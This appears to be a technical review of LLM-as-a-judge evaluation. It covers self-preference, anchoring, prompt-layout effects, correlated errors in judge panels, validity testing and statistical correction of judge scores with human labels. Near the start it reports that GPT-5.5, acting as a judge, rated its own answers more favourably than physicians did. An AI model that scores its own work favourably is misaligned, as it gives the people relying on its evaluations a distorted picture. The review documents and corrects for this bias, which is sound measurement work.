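In Feng and colleagues' clinical study, physicians compared pairs of answers from the clinical AI tool OpenEvidence and three general models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The answers were to 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence and some questions from an existing benchmark. The three general models then judged the same pairs, again without names, so their judgments can be compared with the physicians'.

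The judges and the physicians generally agreed on the best system, OpenEvidence, but disagreed about the order of the rest. The table gives Kendall's tau between each judge's ranking and the physicians'. The last column converts tau into the number of pairs of systems that the judge and the physicians ranked in the same order, assuming that tau is an average over the five qualities rated and that no ranks were tied. Four systems form six pairs, so the five qualities give 30 pairs, and random rankings would match on about 15.

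| Judge | Kendall's tau | Pairs ranked as the physicians ranked them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 of 30 |
| Panel of models | −0.067 | 14 of 30 |

Physicians ranked GPT-5.5's answers last on all five qualities. As a judge, GPT-5.5 rated its own answers much more favorably, especially for accuracy and clinical usefulness. Feng and colleagues describe this as self-preference, but differences in answer length may explain some of the disagreement. GPT-5.5's answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons, and physicians tended to favor longer answers on some qualities.

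The correlations are also rough, because with only four systems a single swapped pair changes tau by a third. The physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equal on accuracy, so the order of those two was close to arbitrary. OpenEvidence also ran the survey, and about half of the physicians had accounts with it, which casts more doubt on its own lead than on the order of the three general models.

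### Hidden names and outside judges

Hiding the author's name is easy and removes one source of bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference across ten judges after controlling for quality, but it did find that labels saying who wrote an answer biased the judges in both directions. Hiding names leaves the style of an answer visible, however, and some judges in K-Bench and the clinical study still appeared to favor their own work after the names were removed.

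Using a judge from outside the competing model families is a stronger remedy. Claude Opus 5 would have come first on K-Bench if Qwen 3.8 Max, the benchmark's one outside judge, had been the only judge. A judge may also favor a related model, so excluding only the model under test isn't enough. Sol ranked GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model from its own family, second of the nine models, while both other judges ranked it fourth. GDPval's grader may favor OpenAI's models in the same way.

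None of these studies tested whether a reference reduces self-preference. A reference should help with the confusion Roytburg and colleagues identified, since a correct one shows the judge that its own answer was wrong. It would help less when both answers are right and the judge prefers the one with familiar wording.

### Scores from an earlier round

When a model revises its work over several rounds, the judge's prompt may include the score from the previous round. The new score may then move toward the old one, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., August 2026) tested eight judges on 20 fixed texts. Some prompts described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score. This previous score was a random number below 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, so it contained no information about the text.

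Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw this information. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.1 8B's hardly changed. With a pass mark of 4, the share of passing verdicts fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1. These are older models, and the result may not hold for current ones.

In follow-up tests on selected judges, including the extra information mattered much more than the exact score. Since the prompt also included an attempt number, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the score. It used only failing scores, so it doesn't show whether a high earlier score would raise the new one.

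Earlier labels can have the same effect as earlier scores. On a company's classification data with human labels, showing the judge a previous label prevented 48% of error corrections and led it to replace 10% of its correct verdicts with the wrong label it was shown.

In the case tested, neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to ignore the earlier score reduced the drop in scores. It is safer to leave the earlier score out and start each judgment with a fresh prompt. This loses little if the evaluator wants an independent verdict on the current version.

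### The scale and the score on the reference

The layout of the scale can also change the result. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou et al., 2025) kept the answers the same and changed how the prompt presented a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows GPT-4o's results on 2,780 answers that people had also scored. The correlations are Spearman correlations, which compare rankings.

| Change to the prompt | Scores that changed | Correlation with human scores |
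|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.567 |
| Descriptions listed from 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 0.584 |
| Descriptions in random order | 22.6% | 0.595 |
| Letters instead of numbers | 18.2% | 0.563 |
| Roman numerals instead of numbers | 16.5% | 0.575 |
| Reference answer labeled 5 | 45.5% | 0.605* |

\* Majority of three runs.

Changing the prompt's layout altered about a fifth of the scores but hardly affected their correlation with human scores. Many of the affected answers were probably on the border between two grades, where a small change to the prompt can alter the verdict. Smaller judges were less stable. Listing the score descriptions from 5 to 1 changed 46% of Qwen3 8B's scores.

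Adding a reference changed the most scores and gave the highest correlation, although some of the gain may come from the three runs. So a prompt that changes many scores can be an improvement if the earlier scores were less accurate.

The score attached to the reference can also bias the judge. When Li and colleagues supplied a reference labeled with a score from 1 to 4, several judges tended to give the candidate a similar score. A full-mark reference didn't have this effect, and it gave the best or nearly the best accuracy. If an evaluator shows the judge only one reference, that reference should be a full-mark answer.

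*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that scores can depend on the order of the criteria as well as the order of the grades. Its remedy is to run the judge with several balanced orders and combine the results. This cancels order effects, but it requires more runs and doesn't correct a judge that is too generous in every order.

Translating the prompt can have a larger effect. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, translated the instructions and the scale from English into the language of the answer. On identical answers, this raised the average score Gemma 3 gave by 0.83 points out of 5 and lowered the average from Aya Expanse, a multilingual model, by 0.32. Gemma's scores with the English prompt had been unusually low, so much of the increase may be a recovery from that. Still, a translated prompt needs its own check before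 its scores are compared with the original's.

Judges given the same prompt can agree on a ranking but differ in how strictly they score. K-Bench's three judges ranked the nine models in nearly the same order, but their average scores ranged from 5.37 to 6.38. A score of 8 meant work that a scientist would accept with minor edits. Two judges scored two models above 8, and the third scored none above it. A claim that a model meets an acceptable standard therefore depends more on the choice of judge than a ranking does.

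### Why more judges may add little

A panel combines the verdicts of several judges, usually by majority vote. It can dilute a bias that only one member has, but it can't remove an error that most members share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this by converting *k* judges into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Here *φ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same items. The table applies the formula to three judges who are each right 80% of the time. The accuracy figures assume that all three give the same verdict on a share *φ* of the items and judge the rest independently.

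| Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 89.6% |
| 0.39 | 1.69 | 85.9% |
| 0.90 | 1.07 | 81.0% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 80.0% |

Three judges who err on the same items cast nearly one vote, and the majority is barely more accurate than any one of them.

Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families, mainly on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority label from 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the equivalent above about 2.6.

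The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel of independent judges. On three other test sets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed on the main task, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences that most people read differently. But ambiguity isn't the whole explanation, because the nine judges were also worth only about two votes on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with fixed correct choices.

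Choosing judges from different companies did little to make their errors independent. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39 between model families and about 0.44 within them, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. An outside judge can therefore reduce self-preference without adding much independent information. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy or estimated error rates closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the simulated independent judges.

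Running the same judge several times helps even less, because its errors are more strongly correlated. Yang and colleagues found that Qwen3 1.7B's accuracy on LLMBar rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This judge is a poor test of voting because it is wrong more than half the time, and independent votes would make such a judge less accurate. Better evidence is that, across all such panels on LLMBar, predictions that assumed independent votes missed the actual accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points, while predictions that allowed for correlated errors missed by 0.8.

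Yang and colleagues also had pairs of judges debate their verdicts. Qwen3 4B and the stronger GLM-5.1 reached 89.7% accuracy together, but GLM-5.1 alone had scored 90.0%. The debates' effect on accuracy is uncertain because the software replaced unreadable replies with a default verdict and didn't record how often this happened.

Panels are still useful when nobody knows which judge is best. Kohli could identify the best panel members only because the correct labels were available. In the clinical study, the panel matched the physicians' rankings less often than Gemini alone did, but an evaluator without the physicians' ratings couldn't have known to choose Gemini.

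The choice of panel members also affects the verdict. In Awuni and colleagues' study, changing the mix of model families on the panel changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a balanced panel. A small panel of judges that are not competing is a sensible precaution against the biases of any one judge. An evaluator still needs human labels on at least some of the answers to find and correct errors that all the judges share.

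## How to test whether a judge measures what it should

An evaluator can test a judge in four main ways: run it again on the same answers, compare its marks with people's, edit answers and check that its marks change when, and only when, they should, or check whether its marks predict an outcome outside the evaluation. Each test provides stronger evidence than the one before, and a judge can pass the earlier tests and fail the later ones.

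| Test | What a good result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | The marks contain little random error | Any error the judge repeats |
| Agreement with people | The marks resemble those of the people who took part | Errors the judge and the people share |
| Controlled edits | The marks respond to the quality under test and ignore some surface features | Qualities and features that nobody edited |
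| Prediction of an outside outcome | The marks carry information about that outcome | Whether the outcome reflects the intended quality |

### Repeated runs

How often a judge repeats its verdict depends on the temperature setting and the difficulty of the questions. Norman and colleagues cite studies in which judges gave the same verdict over 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. In their own tests, average repeatability fell from 0.943 on MT-Bench to 0.911 on the harder JudgeBench. An evaluator should therefore measure repeatability with the same settings and the same kind of questions as the real evaluation.

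A stricter consistency test also needs no human labels. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* swapped the order of answers and looked for circular preferences on 650 questions. Among the 13 judges it compared, the more consistent ones were usually more accurate on two labeled test sets, with rank correlations of about 0.8 and 0.9. But the judges ranged from small open models to GPT-5, and general ability probably improves both consistency and accuracy, so the test is better at screening out poor judges than at choosing between two good ones.

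### Reliability statistics that describe the answers

Some researchers have borrowed statistics from educational testing that need only one run and no correct labels. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that these statistics can describe the answers instead of the judge. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, with a known correct verdict for each of ten checklist items, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark them. KR-20, which measures how consistently the checklist items separate good answers from bad ones, was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts. A perfect judge would therefore have scored about the same, so the low value does not show that the judge was unreliable.

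KR-20 depends on how much the answers differ in the number of items they satisfy. If they all satisfy about the same number, KR-20 is low however accurate the judge is. In simulations with the judge's actual error rate of 4.7%, changing only the spread of the answers moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

Zhu found similar problems with two other statistics. One of them, the dependability index, was between 0.52 and 0.74 for pass-or-fail decisions that were right 90% to 96% of the time. Zhu also criticized a published paper for treating a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge. A simple safeguard is to calculate any such statistic on the correct labels as well, which shows what an error-free judge would score on the same answers.

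### Correlation and agreement

Researchers often compare a judge's marks with people's by calculating a correlation, which ignores how strict the judge is. Suppose a person and a judge mark five answers from 0 to 10:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Judge | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

The judge gives every answer two points more than the person does, so the correlation between their marks is exactly 1. But the judge gets every mark wrong, and Cohen's kappa between the two is −0.14. With a pass mark of 5, the judge passes four answers and the person passes two. The judge therefore ranks the answers perfectly but can't be used to count how many are acceptable.

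*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* recommends interpreting correlation and agreement separately. In the 13 studies it compared, correlations between judges and experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69.

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, used both correlation and kappa to test 54 judges. Three trained annotators compared each of 1,994 answers with a reference and gave it 0, 0.5 or 1. The questions covered general knowledge, technical support and company documents, among other subjects. A judge first had to reach a correlation of 0.80 with the average human mark, and 36 judges did. Han and colleagues then compared each judge's kappa with the annotators to the annotators' average kappa with one another, which was 0.801. Of the 36 judges, 23 agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed among themselves. Another four, which Han and colleagues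 call "super-consistent", agreed with the annotators more closely than that.

Testing agreement rather than correlation is right in principle, but it made little difference here. The 27 judges that passed both tests all had correlations of 0.826 or higher, and the nine that passed only the correlation test all had correlations of 0.823 or lower, so a slightly stricter correlation threshold would have selected the same 27. One likely reason is that the judges used a three-level scale, which leaves little room for a judge to be consistently too generous.

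The difference in kappa between "human-like" and "super-consistent" judges can also be small. Bagel 34B, an open model, counts as super-consistent with a kappa of 0.804, while GPT-4.5 counts as human-like with 0.806.

### The limit set by human disagreement

Even a perfect judge can't fully agree with people who disagree with one another. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, calculates the limit using classical test theory, which treats each human mark as a true score plus a random error. The reliability of the marks, *ρ*, is the share of their variance that comes from the true scores. A perfect judge would return the true scores, and its correlation with the human marks would be

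maximum correlation = √*ρ*

Suppose two equally reliable raters' marks correlate at 0.60 and have only the true scores in common. Each rater's reliability, the share of the variance in their marks that comes from true scores, is then 0.60, and the other 0.40 is error. Averaging the two raters' marks halves the error variance to 0.20 and raises the reliability to 0.60/(0.60 + 0.20), or 0.75.

| Comparison | Correlation |
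|---|---|
| One rater with the other rater | 0.60 |
| A judge as noisy as one rater, with the raters' average | √(0.60 × 0.75) = 0.67 |
| A perfect judge with the raters' average | √0.75 = 0.87 |

A judge that correlates at 0.67 with the average of raters' marks is no more accurate than a single rater, even though two raters correlate at only 0.60 with each other. The judge's correlation is higher only because the average contains less error than one person's marks. Uto notes that essay-scoring studies have often treated agreement between two people as the ceiling, which sets it too low.

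Having more people mark each answer raises the limit on how well a judge's scores can correlate with the average human mark. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) scored the fluency of 130 recordings of English learners, each marked by about 80 trained raters. Pairs of raters correlated at only 0.39 on average, and a single rater correlated with the average of all raters at about 0.62. But that average was so reliable that a perfect scorer could reach a correlation of 0.99 with it.

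Uehara's scorer combined a language model's judgment with measurements of pauses and speaking speed. It reached 0.82 and was closer to the average than 81% of the individual raters. The measurements alone reached 0.76, so the result is only limited evidence for the language model as a judge.

### Why agreement doesn't establish correctness

Uto's calculation assumes that the raters' errors are independent, so errors they share become part of the supposed true score. Suppose 10 of 100 answers contain a mistake that every human marker overlooks. A judge that overlooks the same mistakes agrees with the markers on all 100 answers and scores higher than a better judge that catches them and agrees on only 90.

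In *Judge's Verdict*, the chat version of GPT-5 failed with a kappa of 0.72, while the much older Llama 3 70B passed with 0.81. GPT-5 may have been too strict, or it may have noticed errors that the annotators missed. Han and colleagues acknowledge a similar uncertainty about their super-consistent judges, which could be more accurate than individual annotators or could be oversimplifying difficult cases.

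In measurement theory, agreement with an existing measure of the same quality is called convergent validity. It is one of seven kinds of evidence in the framework that Chehbouni and colleagues apply to judges in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*:

| Kind of validity | Question about the judge's scores |
|---|---|
| Face | Do they look plausible? |
| Content | Do the criteria cover everything that matters? |
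| Convergent | Do they agree with other measures of the same quality? |
| Discriminant | Do they also pick up something else, such as style? |
| Predictive | Do they predict related outcomes? |
| Hypothesis | Do they fit what is already known about the quality? |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on them? |

Chehbouni and colleagues think researchers rely too heavily on convergent validity. Their example is SummEval, a popular set of summaries with human ratings. The original raters scored fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. Three later papers tested judges against these ratings but changed the task. One used a scale from 1 to 3, another also tried a scale from 1 to 100, and the third asked for pairwise comparisons or a score from 1 to 10. Only one of the three gave its judge the original definition of fluency. A high correlation would not show that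 these judges measured the same thing as the original raters.

A judge can also reach agreement by relying on irrelevant cues. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simple programs to predict human preferences from surface features such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters. The programs predicted 67.4% of the human choices in MT-Bench, where guessing would give 50%. In RewardBench, choosing the shorter answer was right 59.7% of the time.

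This makes 70% agreement on such a test weak evidence that a judge understood the answers. It doesn't prove that people voted on length, since good answers may also tend to be longer or better formatted. Evaluators should report how well a simple program matches the same labels.

A judge's performance on preference tests is a poor guide to how well it judges correctness. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 judges on MT-Bench, which tests preference, but 20th on JudgeBench, which tests correctness. The judges' kappas ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench.

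### Controlled edits

A judge could pass every test for bias by giving all answers the same mark, so Chen and colleagues added edits that should change the verdict. They tested seven judges in four domains on how well they judge whether a claim goes further than its evidence.

Suppose a study found that a forecasting method may have helped in one river basin, and a report states: "The method may improve performance in this basin." An evaluator could edit this sentence in two ways:

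- *Harmless edit*: "In this basin, the method may improve performance." The claim is the same, so the judge should still accept it.
- *Edit that changes the meaning*: "The method may improve performance in all basins." The evidence covers only one basin, so the judge should now reject the claim.

A judge that reacts to how different the text looks could get both edits wrong, because the harmless edit rearranges the whole sentence and the other changes only two words.

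To avoid relying on another model's opinion, Chen and colleagues had three people who didn't know which sentence was the original decide whether each edit made the claim stronger. Of 478 edits, 246 that changed the meaning and 96 harmless ones passed this check. The judges then gave graded scores, and Chen and colleagues chose a cut-off for each judge that kept at least 90% of its verdicts unchanged after harmless edits. The table shows four of the seven judges and the overall average.

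| Judge | Verdict unchanged after harmless edits | Verdict changed after edits to the meaning | Same grade when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 56.1% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.8% | 40.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.6% | 24.5% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 97.9% | 9.3% | 97% |
| Average of all seven | 94.5% | 31.9% | 83% |

On average, the judges' verdicts changed after only 31.9% of the edits that altered meaning. Some of those changes were probably due to chance, since harmless edits also changed 5.5% of verdicts.

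Choosing between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Scout by repeatability, shown in the last column, would favor the worse judge for this task. Claude Haiku 4.5 detected the most changes in meaning but was the least likely to give the same text the same grade again, while Llama 4 Scout almost always repeated its grade and detected the fewest changes.

The judges changed their verdict after 44.5% of edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as changing "some" to "all", but after only 21.0% of edits that removed a hedge, such as changing "results suggest M may reduce noise" to "M reduces noise".

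These figures may not apply to the best current judges, because all seven were small, older or low-cost models. The results also depend on the cut-off, since a lower one would register more real changes in meaning but produce more false alarms. The study tested overclaiming, which is harder to spot than some errors that a reference exposes, such as a wrong name in the list of Tudor monarchs.

To test a judge that uses references, an evaluator can take answers known to be correct, reword some of them, and change one important fact in others. The judge should accept the reworded answers and reject those with a changed fact. The test should include several kinds of error, because a judge that catches wrong names may still miss vague answers or a missing condition.

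### Predicting an outside outcome

If a judge's scores are meant to guide a decision, they should predict the outcome the decision is about. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) tests whether Claude Opus 4.6's scores for sales conversations are associated with actual sales. Scores for one criterion, contextual memory, showed no association. The paper argues that this is because memory is irrelevant to sales. If so, a more accurate judge wouldn't help, and the company should change the rubric. Comparing the memory scores with human scores would help confirm this explanation.

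Like raw agreement, predictive accuracy can mislead when one outcome is much more common than the other. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) studies judges that predict which of two versions of a web page won a real experiment. In published collections of these experiments, the new version usually won, so a judge that always chooses it is right about 75% to 85% of the time. Such a judge can't help a company decide which changes to make.

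That paper fixed its hypotheses and predictions in advance, and most of its results were negative. One way of using the judge looked promising, but a test on new data was inconclusive.

Outside outcomes are most informative when they are close to the quality the judge is supposed to measure. If the judge grades code, a good outcome is whether the code it accepted later fails in use. Sales are a poor test of correctness because a persuasive false answer may sell more than an accurate one.

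### The case for judges

Human markers wouldn't pass all of these tests either. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, people were inconsistent on about a third of comparisons in complex tasks, and the best judges were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. The two figures may not cover the same comparisons.

Judges are also much cheaper. Graduate-level researchers in that study averaged 7.3 minutes on each of the easier comparisons, so 1,000 would take them about 120 hours. If each comparison has 2,000 input tokens (short pieces of text), GPT-5.4 could read all 1,000 for about $5 at the April 2026 price that Norman and colleagues list. Its output and a second pass with the answers swapped would cost extra.

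For simple marking against a reference, judges are often as good as non-expert graders. In *Judge's Verdict*, half of the judges agreed with human annotators at least as much as the annotators agreed with each other. The annotators had university degrees and experience with similar work. The evidence is weaker for specialist tasks, such as marking university-level proofs.

A judge can apply the same instructions to thousands of answers, and another team can repeat the evaluation if the same model is still available. Chehbouni and colleagues warn against assuming without evidence that judges can stand in for people, evaluate competently, work at scale and save money, though they don't reject the use of judges.

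### What a judge report should contain

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for reporting on judges. It has 45 questions about the context, the criteria, the trials that led to the final judge, the judge itself and its evaluation. Researchers should give the exact model version, the date they used it, the full prompt and the method for turning its output into a score, because companies can update or withdraw a model without notice.

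Norman and colleagues propose a shorter set of checks, in which evaluators report agreement corrected for chance, show the judge each pair in both orders, and repeat each judgment at least three times. Evaluators would also use at least two test sets, one labeled for preference and one for correctness. Yang and colleagues would have evaluators report how often the software couldn't read the judge's output and what it did in those cases.

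Zhu recommends reporting wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately, both overall and for each checklist item. Zhu's own study shows what some of the main entries in a report could look like:

| What to report | Zhu's judge |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Claude Haiku 4.5, version of October 1, 2025, temperature 1.0 |
| Material | 210 constructed answers to 15 science questions, ten checklist items each |
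| Unreadable output | 30 of the 210 answers, all from three questions |
| Wrong acceptances | 10.4% of missing items (95% interval: 5.5% to 15.5%) |
| Wrong rejections | 0.1% of items present (95% interval: 0.0% to 0.3%) |
| Where the errors occurred | 25 of 85 errors came from five of the 130 checklist items |
| Effect of rewording the prompt | Not measured |

The report should also state which uses the evidence supports. The judge's total scores correlated with the correct totals at 0.92 but were too high by an average of 0.46 points out of ten, so the judge is better suited to ranking these answers than to stating how complete they are. *LLJ Cards* emphasizes that validity depends on the context, so a good result on science answers would not justify using the same judge on legal memos without a new test.

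## How human labels correct a judge's errors

An evaluator who knows how often a judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects answers can use the judge's pass rate to estimate the model's true accuracy. Epidemiologists have used the same method since the 1970s to estimate from an imperfect test how common a disease is. The correction requires human labels, and the main practical question is how far a judge can reduce the number needed.

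### From the pass rate to the true accuracy

Let *t* be the model's true accuracy, *q*₁ the judge's sensitivity and *q*₀ its specificity. The judge passes a share *q*₁ of the correct answers and a share 1 − *q*₀ of the wrong ones, so its pass rate is

*p* = *t* × *q*₁ + (1 − *t*)(1 − *q*₀)

Suppose that the sensitivity is 95% and the specificity is 90%. The formula then becomes *p* = 0.10 + 0.85*t*.

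| True accuracy | Judge's pass rate | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 61.0% | +1.0 |
| 66.7% | 66.7% | 0 |
| 90% | 86.5% | −3.5 |
| 98% | 93.3% | −4.7 |
| 100% | 95.0% | −5.0 |

The judge overrates weak models, because they produce many wrong answers that it can mistakenly accept, and underrates strong ones. The two kinds of error cancel when a model's true accuracy is (1 − *q*₀)/(2 − *q*₀ − *q*₁), which is 0.10/0.15, or 66.7%. The judge also shrinks every gap between models to 85% of its true size, so a 2-point lead looks like 1.7 points.

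Solving the equation for *t* gives the correction formula:

*t* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

For a pass rate of 93.3%, this formula gives a corrected rate of 0.833/0.85, or 98%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) recommend the formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and derive a confidence interval for that rate.

The correction formula's denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts wrong answers as often as correct ones. A low J makes the correction unstable because the formula divides every error by it. If J is 0.2, a 1-point error in the pass rate becomes a 5-point error in the estimated accuracy.

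In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the judge's error rates from answers that people have labeled, and small mistakes in these estimates can noticeably change the corrected accuracy. If the true sensitivity is 95% but the evaluator's estimate is 97%, the corrected accuracy in the example falls from 98% to 95.7%. If the estimate is 93%, the formula gives an impossible 100.4%. Estimates based on 200 labels are commonly off by two percentage points. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same error model to test whether a system meets a required standard, and reports a large loss of statistical power when the error rates are estimated rather than known.

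### When the error rates differ between models

If the judge has the same error rates for every model, its errors shrink the gaps between scores but leave the order unchanged. The order can change if one model's mistakes are harder to detect. Suppose that model A is right 90% of the time and model B 88%, and that the judge accepts 95% of each model's correct answers. It rejects 90% of A's wrong answers but only 60% of B's, because B's sound more convincing. The judge then passes 86.5% of A's answers and 88.4% of B's.

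Applying A's error rates to both models increases B's false lead from 1.9 to 2.2 points. The correction gives the right accuracy for A, 90%, but overestimates B's at 92.2%.

A judge that agrees closely with people can still rank two models in the wrong order. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge with agreement *r* can overrate one model by 1 − *r* and underrate another by the same amount. With 95% agreement on each model, the judge can therefore reverse a true gap of almost 10 points in the worst case.

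They also describe a case in which the judge reverses the ranking. Suppose a judge without a reference answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right and uses its own answers as the key. One model gets the same 80 right and 5 more, so its true score is 85, but the judge gives it 95 because it shares the judge's mistakes on the other 15. A better model gets the same 80 right and 15 more, so its true score is 95, but the judge marks those 15 as wrong and gives it 85.

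Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar reversal in real data. Two judges graded biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
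| Correction formula, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Correction formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |

The shared correction more than doubled the error when Mistral Large was the judge, and its 95% confidence intervals excluded the true value for both judges. Using separate error rates removed this false certainty but widened the intervals to about 100 points. Both judges marked Gemma's answers very poorly, with a J of 0.09 for Mistral Large and 0.18 for Gemma 4 31B.

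Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and advises against using the same correction across models when the values clearly differ. But this check can miss problems. On mathematics questions, the two models' J values did not differ significantly, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 or 5.7 points behind when it was 0.3 points ahead.

### Subtracting the judge's average error

Another method, prediction-powered inference, corrects the score without estimating sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample of the model's answers. The evaluator measures the judge's average error on that sample and subtracts it from the judge's pass rate on the remaining answers.

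Suppose the judge passes 86.5% of 2,000 answers. On another 200 answers, it passes 172 and people pass 179, so the judge's pass rate is 3.5 points too low. Adding 3.5 points to 86.5% gives a corrected estimate of 90%.

This estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, as long as the labels are correct and the sample is random. The judge's quality affects only the precision. For *n* judged answers and *m* labeled ones, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance as

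*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + [(1 − *t*)(1 − *q*₀) + *t*(1 − *q*₁) − (*t* − *p*)²]/*m*

With the same judge and a true accuracy of 90%, the variance is 0.1168/2,000 + 0.0538/200, or about 0.00033, which gives a standard error of 0.018. The 200 labels alone would give a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/200), or 0.021. Matching the combined estimate's precision without the judge would take 275 labels, so 2,000 verdicts from a fairly good judge add as much precision as about 75 extra labels.

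More judge verdicts would add little precision, because most of the variance comes from the 200 human labels. Even with unlimited verdicts, the estimate would be only as precise as one based on about 335 human labels alone.

A tuned version of the method gives the judge less weight:

estimate = human pass rate + *λ* × (judge's pass rate on unlabeled answers − judge's pass rate on labeled answers)

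Setting *λ* to 1 gives the ordinary method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value in this example is about 0.60. The table compares the methods, assuming 180 of the 200 labeled answers are correct.

| Method | Standard error | Equivalent number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0.0212 | 200 |
| Correction formula | 0.0210 | 205 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.0181 | 275 |
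| Tuned version | 0.0149 | 405 |

The correction formula does poorly because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. It doesn't use the share of correct answers in the random sample (180 of 200), which is already a good estimate of the model's accuracy. Its advantage, which Lee and colleagues emphasize, is that the labeled answers don't need to have the same mix of correct and wrong answers as the test. This helps only if the judge's error rates are the same on the labeled answers and the test, and Fiedler's results show that they may not be.

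Prediction-powered inference normally needs new labels for each model, so it also corrects for biases that affect one model more than another. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) illustrates this with simulated data in which a new prompt made a system's feedback plainer and shorter. The true improvement was 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge was biased toward long texts and scored the new version 0.08 points lower than the old one. With 15 human labels for each version, the corrected estimate was an improvement of 1.43 points.

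The method worked less well in Fiedler's biology test. The tuned version correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 or 13.7 points instead of 4.8.

When labels are scarce, the tuned method can also do worse than the labels alone, because the evaluator has to estimate *λ* from the same few labels (Eyre and Madras, 2024, *Regression for the Mean*). Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed scores, the tuned method does better than the labels alone only if the judge's correlation with the human labels exceeds 1/√(*m* − 2), which is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.07 with 200. The judge in the example has a correlation of 0.75, above both thresholds. The rule for pass-or-fail verdicts is more complicated, but in one of the paper's examples the tuned method was best across the whole plausible range with 50 labels and not with 20.

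### The factor-two limit

In the example, 200 labels with the tuned method gave an estimate as precise as about 405 labels would give without the judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

The proof has two steps. The first shows that the greatest possible gain depends only on the correlation *ρ* between the judge's verdicts and the true ones:

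maximum gain = 1/(1 − *ρ*²)

A gain of 2 means that 100 labels combined with the judge's scores give an estimate as precise as 200 labels alone. The tuned method reaches this maximum when the number of judged answers is unlimited and the evaluator knows the best *λ*. The second step shows that *ρ*² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge's agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the model's accuracy.

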